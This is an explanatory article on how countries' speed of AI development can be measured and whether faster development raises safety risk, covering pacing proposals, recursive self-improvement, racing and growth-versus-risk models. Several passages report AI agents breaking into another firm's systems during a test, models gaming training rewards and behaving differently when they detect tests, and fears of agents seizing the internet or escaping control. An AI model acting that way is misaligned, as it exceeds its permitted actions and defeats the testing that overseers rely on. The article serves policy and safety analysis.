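# Does faster national AI development raise safety risk, and how can countries' speed be compared?

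## What speed, lead and safety risk mean for a country

A handful of companies build frontier AI models, the most capable in existence at a given date. Governments increasingly treat those companies' progress as a national matter in which a country can be ahead or behind. People disagree about whether a country that develops AI quickly makes dangerous outcomes more likely. Some of the disagreement is about danger, but much of it arises because "speed" can refer to several quantities, and a country can be fast on one and slow on another.

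Safety risk means the chance of serious harm from AI through accident or loss of control, through misuse, or through conflict between states. Safeguards are measures that make such harm less likely: training a model to behave as its makers intend, testing it, protecting it from theft, having it refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, and regulating AI.

### What makes development national

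Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, assigns each model to the country of the company that developed it. By that rule, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. Most companies are easy to assign to a country. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, DeepSeek and Alibaba are Chinese, and Mistral AI is French. Google DeepMind is harder because Google is American but DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Epoch's data list it under both countries. The choice affects which country was in the lead in late 2025, when DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in the world for about three weeks. Britain led during those weeks if DeepMind counts as British.

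AI development also depends on more countries than the one where the company is based. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The data centre may be in a third country and the investors in a fourth. Regulators have power over companies that work or sell on their territory, so a government that wants to speed AI up or slow it down controls only some of what development depends on. It may also choose to leave the decisions to the companies. The Trump administration has encouraged American developers to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), so American safety practice is often the practice of a few firms.

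A national frontier is the best model from any company in the country. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, 13 models set a new world record between September 2024 and June 2026. Ten came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. If OpenAI had stopped work for six months, the American frontier would still have risen, though probably more slowly.

### Five things called speed

A country's level is how capable its best models are on a given date. One common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. In the data of 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the top score, 162.5. Its 90% confidence interval, 159.3 to 165.8, includes the scores of several rivals.

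The other measure comes from METR, an independent American organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, and it usually finishes them much faster.

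Both yardsticks rest mostly on tidy tasks with computer-checkable answers, and results on ordinary work look weaker. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed only 46% of its own research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon charts badly overstate what AI can do, and that the discrepancy is growing. The two figures cover different models and tasks, so they are not directly comparable. Still, anyone making a claim about a country's level needs to specify which tasks it covers.

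The rate of progress is how much capability a country's best models gain per unit of time. The measured rate depends on the scale used for capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which tasks each model solves. It finds that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Suppose a country that is behind makes the first jump in a year while the leader makes the second. The two would look equally fast by growth in time horizon, but the leader would have made more progress.

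The rate of AI progress can be easier to estimate than the level of capability. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error.

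Acceleration is a change in the rate of progress. In November 2026 METR reported on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall best guess was that speed had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*. METR attributed most of the change to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, but Anthropic redacted much of the reasoning behind that attribution, so outsiders cannot fully check it. The finding also covers only one company, and the American frontier accelerates only if the leading company does or if an accelerating company overtakes it.

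A country's lead over another can be measured in two ways. The capability gap is the difference between the two countries' best models on a given date, in points on a stated scale. The lag is the time between one country's best model reaching a given level and the other's reaching it. Both measures normally use public models, which can mislead because companies may have better models they haven't released. METR found three unreleased Anthropic models that were better than any model then public. If the leading country's companies hold models back for longer than their rivals do, measurements based on public models will understate its lead.

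Speed can also mean how quickly the use of AI spreads, counting how many people, firms and agencies use it and for how much of their work. This can differ from the pace of development because people need time to fit AI into what they do, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl note in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Use can also grow quickly where people are keen to adopt AI. At OpenAI, for example, the median researcher's daily use of AI, valued at list prices, rose 62% between September and October 2026. A country with no frontier developer could still be among the fastest by this measure.

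### Two invented countries

One country can be developing AI faster than another and still be behind it. Suppose country A's best model scores 150 and country B's scores 130, and A's best score rises by 10 points a year while B's rises by 14. B is improving 40% faster, and after two years it has cut the gap from 20 points to 12, with A at 170 and B at 158. At these rates, B needs another three years to catch up.

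Now suppose A speeds up from 6 points a year to 14 after year 2, and B follows the same path one year later.

| Year | A's best model | B's best model | Gap in points | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 94 | 6 | 1 year |
| 1 | 106 | 100 | 6 | 1 year |
| 2 | 112 | 106 | 6 | 1 year |
| 3 | 126 | 112 | 14 | 1 year |
| 4 | 140 | 126 | 14 | 1 year |

The gap more than doubles while the lag stays the same, so B can appear to be losing ground or keeping up, depending on which measure is used. When the leader's rate is steady, the gap equals the lag multiplied by that rate. A gap of 6 points is a lag of one year when the leader gains 6 points a year, but only about five months when it gains 14. Real lags are harder to calculate because scores are uncertain and new models raise them in jumps.

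### How capability crosses borders

Unlike the invented countries, real countries can use each other's AI models. An open-weight model has trained parameters (the numbers that make up the finished model) that anyone can download, run and modify. Companies that keep the parameters private and sell access over the internet can watch for abuse and cut a user off. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, and a user with some skill can train it to stop refusing requests. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are both open-weight. Epoch's data include a test of DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, run through Fireworks, an American hosting company.

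Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The new model gains some of the other's skill, and its developer spends less than it otherwise would. Companies do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A rival can do it too, by asking someone else's model many questions and collecting the answers. Part of a follower's speed may therefore come from the leader, and a leader that speeds up may speed up its followers too.

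### Three kinds of risk

The risks of accident and loss of control depend most directly on the rate of progress and on acceleration, because these set how long developers have to examine one model before the next arrives. The danger can start before a model is released. In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into another firm's systems during a test, in what the company calls the Hugging Face incident. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in his response to METR's report, which ETV Bharat reproduced, that how quickly progress accelerates determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase.

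Misuse risk depends more on whether any available model is good enough to help an attacker, and on who can get hold of it. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, lists automated cyber attacks and the spread of expertise in chemical and biological weapons among the risks that could emerge quickly. A country that is a year behind but publishes its models' weights could add more to these risks than a leader that keeps its models private and monitors their users. The lag does give defenders some months to prepare between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability.

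The risk of conflict between states depends on the gap between them and on how large each government expects it to become. Karnofsky's list also includes "power imbalances caused by rapid changes in R&D capacity". A government that expects to fall far behind may act rashly while it still can, and one that is far ahead may be tempted to use its advantage. In the second invented case, if military advantage depends on the gap in points, the accelerating leader gains advantage even though its rival is no further behind in time. Fear of falling behind is strongest in a race, a contest in which arriving first is worth much more than arriving second.

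The rate of AI development matters for policy because, as Karnofsky describes, it is hard to regulate a risk that does not exist yet, but a government that waits until the risk is well understood may act too late.

### The current pace

According to Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the frontier on the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Models not trained to do this gained 6 points a year. METR's time horizons have also grown fast. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced them, found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and in January 2026 METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. However, METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks behind those figures,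 Time Horizon 1.1. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and one of its researchers called the measurement "extremely noisy", as Lee reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse where the work called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

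### The three views

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

There are three main views on how the speed of AI development affects safety risk. The first is that faster development raises risk because AI capabilities grow more quickly than people can test, secure and govern them. The second is that faster development can lower risk, for example by keeping a more careful country in the lead or by producing defensive tools sooner. The third is that safeguards matter more than speed, so a fast country with strong safeguards may be safer than a slow country with weak ones.

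They disagree about how to measure a country's speed, how large the leads are, whether competition makes developers neglect safety work, and how much safety practice differs between countries. They also disagree about whether the risk would fall if one country slowed down, or whether the frontier would just move elsewhere.

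## The view that faster development raises risk

Companies can make AI models more capable by spending more on chips, data and automated research. Understanding a model, testing it and writing rules for it depend more on human work, which is harder to speed up. Those who think faster development is riskier therefore expect safeguards to fall further behind as development speeds up.

Amodei made the best-known recent case for this view when he called for a slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 but does now, for two reasons. The first is that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face incident. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more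 capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

### What its holders ask for

Amodei, who does not want to halt training, first proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to give this access whatever its rivals did. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes that difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive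 self-improvement.

Many people who build frontier models share the worry. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison, a software developer and blogger, later counted 1,324. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow development to gain time, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

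In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, find three claims implicit in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow down is a good way to address those risks. A reader can accept the first two and still doubt the third. Fist and Khan are uncertain about the danger and note that slower progress could delay new cures. They favour preparations that would have few downsides if the fears proved overblown.

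In late September, 22 researchers set out the danger of automated research at length in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI research done by AI compresses years of progress into months or less. The researchers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to a Greek news report on the paper, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they want auditors inside frontier companies, limits on how fast capabilities may grow, and the power to stop high-stakes experiments.

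These proposals rest on at least five different ways in which speed could raise risk. Each could be true while the others are false.

### Less time for alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. If capabilities grow faster, models reach a dangerous level sooner and alignment researchers have less time to prepare. Extra money cannot fully make up for the lost time, because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

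Suppose models become dangerous at a score 28 points above today's best on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Nobody knows the real number. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, researchers would have two years before models reached that score. If automation doubled the pace, they would have one. Amodei wants "an extra year or two". In this example, progress would have to slow from 14 points a year to about 9 to gain one year, or to 7 to gain two.

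Amodei also thinks how useful extra time is depends on which models researchers can study. He compares alignment work on 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Current models can, so he thinks researchers can now learn far more from them. By this reasoning, a year's delay in 2023 would have helped little, and a year's delay would help most just before models become dangerous.

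If lack of time is the problem, researchers should keep finding the same kinds of fault in successive generations of models, with the fixes arriving late. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives some examples of faults. AI systems have knowingly broken rules to earn rewards in training, and frontier systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. These examples are evidence of unsolved problems, but they don't prove that another year would solve them. The case for more time would weaken if serious faults became rarer with each generation despite rapid progress, or if AI systems sped up alignment research as much as they speed up everything else.

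### Shorter testing before release

A model loses much of its commercial value when a better one appears. If a company's model stays at the frontier for six months, a four-week test takes up about a sixth of that time, but if it stays there for only two months, the test takes up nearly half. Models that can work alone for days also need longer tests than models that only answer questions. Companies therefore have a growing reason to shorten tests even as their models need longer ones, and more faults reach users.

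Testing before release may also come too late, because a model can be dangerous as soon as its developer starts using it internally. Amodei's November outline therefore includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Independent testers would examine new models, and the government could block unsafe ones.

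The number of days outside testers get with each model and the number of serious faults found only after release would show whether speed is reducing testing. If testers got fewer days and more faults were found late, that would strongly support this explanation. If test periods held steady while new models came out more often, the explanation would look wrong. Testers may also have enough time but poor tests. When a model recognises a test and behaves well throughout, another month of the same test may reveal nothing.

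### Slow laws and institutions

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts slow political institutions with AI models that went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. At 14 points a year on the Epoch index, models would improve by 21 points during the 18 months a law might take to pass, slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. According to InfoCom, the harms Chan and colleagues fear if capabilities outpace society include pandemics that AI helps to cause, cyber attacks on critical infrastructure and widespread disruption of the labour market.

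Governments can sometimes act quickly, however. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. A government can apparently act on a single model within weeks when it already has the legal power. Writing new laws that keep up with AI is harder. If new laws keep arriving with definitions and thresholds that no longer fit the best models, institutions are too slow. Laws that stay useful across several generations of models, perhaps by requiring an independent audit of whichever model is most capable, would be evidence that institutions can keep up.

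A weakness in this part of the case is that legislators often wait for visible harm before they act. If they do so with AI, slower development would delay the law along with the harm, and society would be no better prepared when the harm came.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems that take over research tasks help build better AI systems, which can then take over more of the research. GovAI, the research centre where the paper's lead author Alan Chan works, published a summary of how this might happen. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, but companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems did 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

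Whether the loop accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, which Chan and colleagues call *r*. In simplified form, *r* is the number of times AI capability doubles when research effort doubles. If *r* is 1.5, doubling effort produces 1.5 doublings of capability. Because the AI systems are the researchers, effort then rises by 1.5 doublings, which produces 2.25 doublings of capability, then about 3.4, and so on. If *r* is 0.7, the gains shrink from 0.7 doublings to 0.49 to 0.34, and the loop fades out.

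According to 董, in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news report, the paper gives central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 for *r*, based on past data from three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research and returns stayed that high, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Both conditions are uncertain. InfoCom reports that the paper lists reasons the explosion might not happen: limited hardware, tasks that resist automation, and diminishing returns to research.

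A fast loop also gives people less time to find mistakes. Suppose an AI system that prepares training data has a slight tendency to cheat on tests, and its successor inherits it. The successor then does a larger share of the next round of research, with less human checking. If a new generation arrives every six months, a three-month investigation can find the fault before the next one is released, but if one arrives every five weeks, two more generations will have been built from the flawed one before the investigation ends.

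Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research is automated, how fast their models improve, how they divide their research spending and to what extent AI makes high-stakes research decisions. Those figures would do much to settle the question. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, supports the claim that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but it doesn't show that mistakes are compounding. To show that, investigators would have to trace faults in new models back to work done by earlier ones. The fear would look exaggerated if progress levelled off as more research was automated, or if AI reviewers caught faults sooner than human reviewers do.

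### Rivalry that takes resources from safety

Rendall and colleagues argue that an unsafe advanced AI system is faster and easier to build than a safe one. A developer whose main goal is to be first therefore has a reason to move staff, money and computing power out of safety work. Its rivals see it gain ground and do the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI leaders increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary, but that no single lab can risk slowing down alone.

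Governments could reason in the same way. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. The outcome may also depend on the least cautious developer, even if most are careful. A 2020 study that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

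In this argument, rivalry causes the risk, and speed is partly a result of rivalry. Two slow countries in a bitter contest could neglect safety, while a fast country with no rival would have less reason to. The best evidence would be the share of staff and computing power that companies give to safety before and after a competitor catches up. Amodei gives a reason why that share might not fall. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he claims that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He is describing his own company's strategy, and he concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field.

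### Speed itself, or only racing?

Rendall and colleagues object mainly to racing. They see three dangers in a contest between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

The simplest argument for this view is that a country may lose a race it helped to start. At most one side can win, and it may not be the United States. Some proponents argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but may feel forced to if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

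They also fear that a race could lead to war. It would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides might overrate their chances, and a country that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear power's data centres over apparently harmless research. They reply that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to stop a shift in power, and that an intelligence explosion visible from outside could look just as threatening.

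They consider loss of control the new danger. A race would shorten the time for alignment research, make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety, and encourage secrecy. They admit that nobody knows how likely a superintelligent system is to escape control, but they think the possible result, human extinction, is too serious to ignore.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded the opposite in 2024, arguing that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that his plan assumes both that China would not attack first and that the American government would use its lead for safety. They doubt the second assumption because the Trump administration has sought dominance in AI while showing little concern for alignment. They prefer joint safety research, because whichever country won the race would then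 know more about how to align its system.

Amodei objects to the rate of progress itself, but he wants the United States to stay ahead and keep its export controls on China. In his November essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A policy can therefore satisfy him and still worry opponents of racing, because Qian, a researcher at GovAI, warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating speed. Chan and colleagues fear both the acceleration itself and that it could turn a small lead into a decisive one.

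Others think slowing down is too weak a remedy. The American legislators Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI too powerful for humans to control. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety practices, and that even the best of those practices are far from adequate.

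### Would the extra time be wasted?

A slowdown does not by itself make anything safer. Companies could use the extra months for marketing, or to stockpile chips for a sudden jump when the slowdown ends. Amodei accepts that supporters of a slowdown have to explain what the time is for. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the uses he lists include better day-to-day operations, alignment, longer testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

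The objection is weaker if safety work is already under way. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety while the frontier rises by 14 points a year. They put in about 71 person-years for each point gained. If the pace halves and staffing stays the same, that increases to about 143. A slowdown therefore helps unless companies cut safety work in proportion. It helps less if progress on safety depends on an idea that nobody is close to having, or on more capable models.

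Safety thresholds would also make it harder for companies to waste the time. Amodei's November outline includes thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further, so a company that did nothing during the delay would wait longer. Anthropic has tried a voluntary version, delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Such thresholds depend on reliable tests, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may pass without being safe.

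## The view that faster development can lower risk

Slowing AI development can reduce safety if advanced AI would have protected people from other dangers. It might help governments avoid wars or doctors spot new diseases early, and each year without it leaves people exposed to those dangers.

Supporters of fast development often conflate two arguments. The first, about absolute speed, is that the sooner the world gets through a dangerous period, the less time there is for something to go wrong. The second, about relative speed, is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, the most careful country should build it first. These arguments can conflict. Under the first, fast progress in China is as welcome as fast progress in the United States, but under the second it is a danger if the United States is the more careful country.

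### Yearly risk and one-time risk

The world runs some risk of nuclear war every year, and the total risk grows as long as the weapons exist. Economists and philosophers call this state risk, because it depends on the state of the world. Other risks arise once, during a change, such as the first time a company switches on a system that can outwit its makers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this step risk and Toby Ord called it transition risk, according to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*.

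If *H* is the sum of the yearly hazards over a period, the total state risk, meaning the chance of at least one catastrophe, is 1 − exp(−*H*). At a hazard of 0.2% a year, *H* is 0.1 over 50 years and the chance is 9.5%. Over 500 years, *H* is 1 and the chance is 63%.

Suppose other dangers pose a 0.2% risk each year, and advanced AI would end them if the transition went well. A year's delay then lowers total risk only if it cuts the transition risk by more than about 0.2 percentage points, which is often easy to achieve. If the transition risk starts at 20% and each year of safety work removes a tenth of what is left, the first year of delay cuts the transition risk by 2 points, more than ten times the risk it adds from other dangers. Each further year of delay lowers total risk until about year 22, when the transition risk is down to about 2%. If safety work achieved almost nothing, or the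 transition risk were already tiny, delay would not lower total risk.

The case for hurrying also depends on AI removing other dangers that people have made. If nuclear weapons remained just as threatening afterwards, hurrying would not make the world safer. If AI made engineered diseases easier to produce, the yearly risk would rise after the transition, strengthening the case for delay. Natural disasters hardly affect the calculation, since one estimate puts the natural risk of human extinction below 1 in 870,000 a year.

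### Passing through the dangerous years faster

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the most developed version of the argument about absolute speed. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is the former OpenAI researcher who wants America to build a lead. They define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

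In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. The world passes through each level of technology once, and faster progress means less time at each level. Suppose a dangerous stretch of technology carries a risk of 0.5% a year. The chance of catastrophe is 18% if the world takes 40 years to get through it and 9.5% if it takes 20. If technology stops halfway, the 0.5% yearly risk continues forever and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Speeding up can raise next year's risk, because more dangerous technology arrives sooner, and still lower the total. They imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might fall at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

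Faster development lowers risk only if the yearly risk of catastrophe eventually falls towards zero. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the yearly risk could fall because people become more careful as they get richer. A richer society values extra consumption less and survival more, so it gives up more for safety. The yearly risk can then rise and later fall even if every new technology is more dangerous than the last. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with pollution that gets worse as a country industrialises and better once it can afford to clean up.

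In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model, the yearly risk is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of potential consumption that people don't give up for safety. They assume that β is larger than α, so a society can always lower its risk by holding consumption steady and putting all its new output into safety. Long-term survival is possible in this model only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, is above 1. They think the evidence supports a γ above 1.

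In their worked example, the risk today is 0.1% a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. If the leap itself brought a one-time risk of more than about 1.1%, it would make the world less safe overall.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat transition risk separately and find that faster development could raise or lower it. Doubling the pace halves the time it takes to develop a given set of technologies, but it may also raise the danger per year. If the danger per year doubles, the total risk stays the same. If it triples, the total rises by half. Good policy can make faster development less risky overall, because one safety measure may guard against several experiments at once, as when a city tests its waste water for new diseases. They acknowledge that their model exaggerates this effect,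 since much safety equipment protects only one laboratory.

In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". That rate may also have an upper limit. In *Strategy* (2026), the business blog 2PM quotes a passage explaining that faster growth increases transition risk if danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experiments, but still tells its readers that risk "is outrun". Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper supports the weaker conclusion that permanent stagnation is unsafe, which Amodei could accept while still wanting AI companies to slow down.

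### What the growth argument takes for granted

The argument works only if dangerous and protective technologies speed up together. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safeguards improve on a fixed timetable while the dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of survival falls from above zero to zero. AI may be closer to this example than to their main model, because laws and much of alignment research are hard to speed up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering diseases may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Limiting frontier AI but not medicine or clean energy could be a similar policy.

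Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments choose the best trade-off between consumption and safety, or eventually will. According to a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected that an earlier draft treated safety policy as a single decision by the whole world. Real governments compete, and each counts mainly the harm to its own citizens, so they may spend too little on safety however rich they become. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing technology lowers total risk only if policy fails severely enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of wealth, but they don't rule out such a failure.

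Growing wealth makes a society safer only if someone chooses to spend it on safety, and AI systems may end up making that choice. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes an economy run by AI systems whose values became fixed before anyone realised that growth was dangerous. These systems might underestimate the risk and do nothing about it.

### How much risk is worth taking

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper that became a 2024 article in *American Economic Review: Insights*, the economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for the benefits of AI. People sometimes cite him in favour of speed, but whether a risk is worth accepting is a different question from whether faster development lowers it.

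In Jones's first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. After *T* years the total risk is 1 − exp(−0.01*T*). If γ is 1, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of ending the human race. If γ is 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with a risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the best choice is never to start. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate how sensitive the answer is.

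His second model has a single risk at the moment of adoption. The table gives the largest risk worth taking if AI raised growth from 2% to 10% a year.

| How quickly extra consumption loses value (γ) | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make far more difference than greater wealth if γ is 2 or 3, because extra wealth soon adds little to a person's welfare, while a lower risk of dying from disease can directly offset a higher risk of dying from AI. In the right-hand column, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years.

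This result depends on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. He also leaves out safety research, and says that it may be best to delay using AI until the risk can fall no further. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to allow for safety progress during a pause, but an error in the code hid some of the results. With the error corrected, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

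### Hurry first, pause later

Bostrom (2026) makes a more direct case for hurrying in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but the patient may die first. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If AI kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. In that case, launching now would increase the average person's expected lifespan as long as the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is below 97%.

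That threshold applies only if the alternative is to wait forever. Once Bostrom allows for delay and safety progress, the best wait is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. This is much shorter than the 22 years in the earlier example because he counts ordinary deaths as a harm of waiting. A person with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying each year, compared with the 0.2% a year used above for catastrophes. If the earlier example counts these deaths and keeps the same 20% transition risk and rate of safety progress, the best delay falls from about 22 years to less than one.

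In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to build the new system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks and months after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly and use it to help them. In his view, the pause should be short if the system keeps passing safety tests and longer if it keeps failing them.

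His conclusion rests on considering only the interests of people alive today. Someone who also counts future generations would accept many ordinary deaths to avoid a small increase in the risk of extinction, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that this could justify very long delays. In a note at the head of the online edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also intended to work out the timing that minimises the risk of extinction, but left it for later. His plan would also go badly wrong if companies hurried through the first stage and then were unwilling to pause, perhaps because a rival was a few weeks behind.

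### The overhang argument

Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could do harm. One that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it matters. An exemption for national security could push research into secret military projects. The overhang argument is that if companies stop training more capable models while chips and algorithms keep improving, they can use all the improvements at once when training restarts. AI would then advance in a sudden jump, giving society no chance to get used to the models in between. In an extreme case, dangerous models might by then run on ordinary home computers, where nobody could control them.

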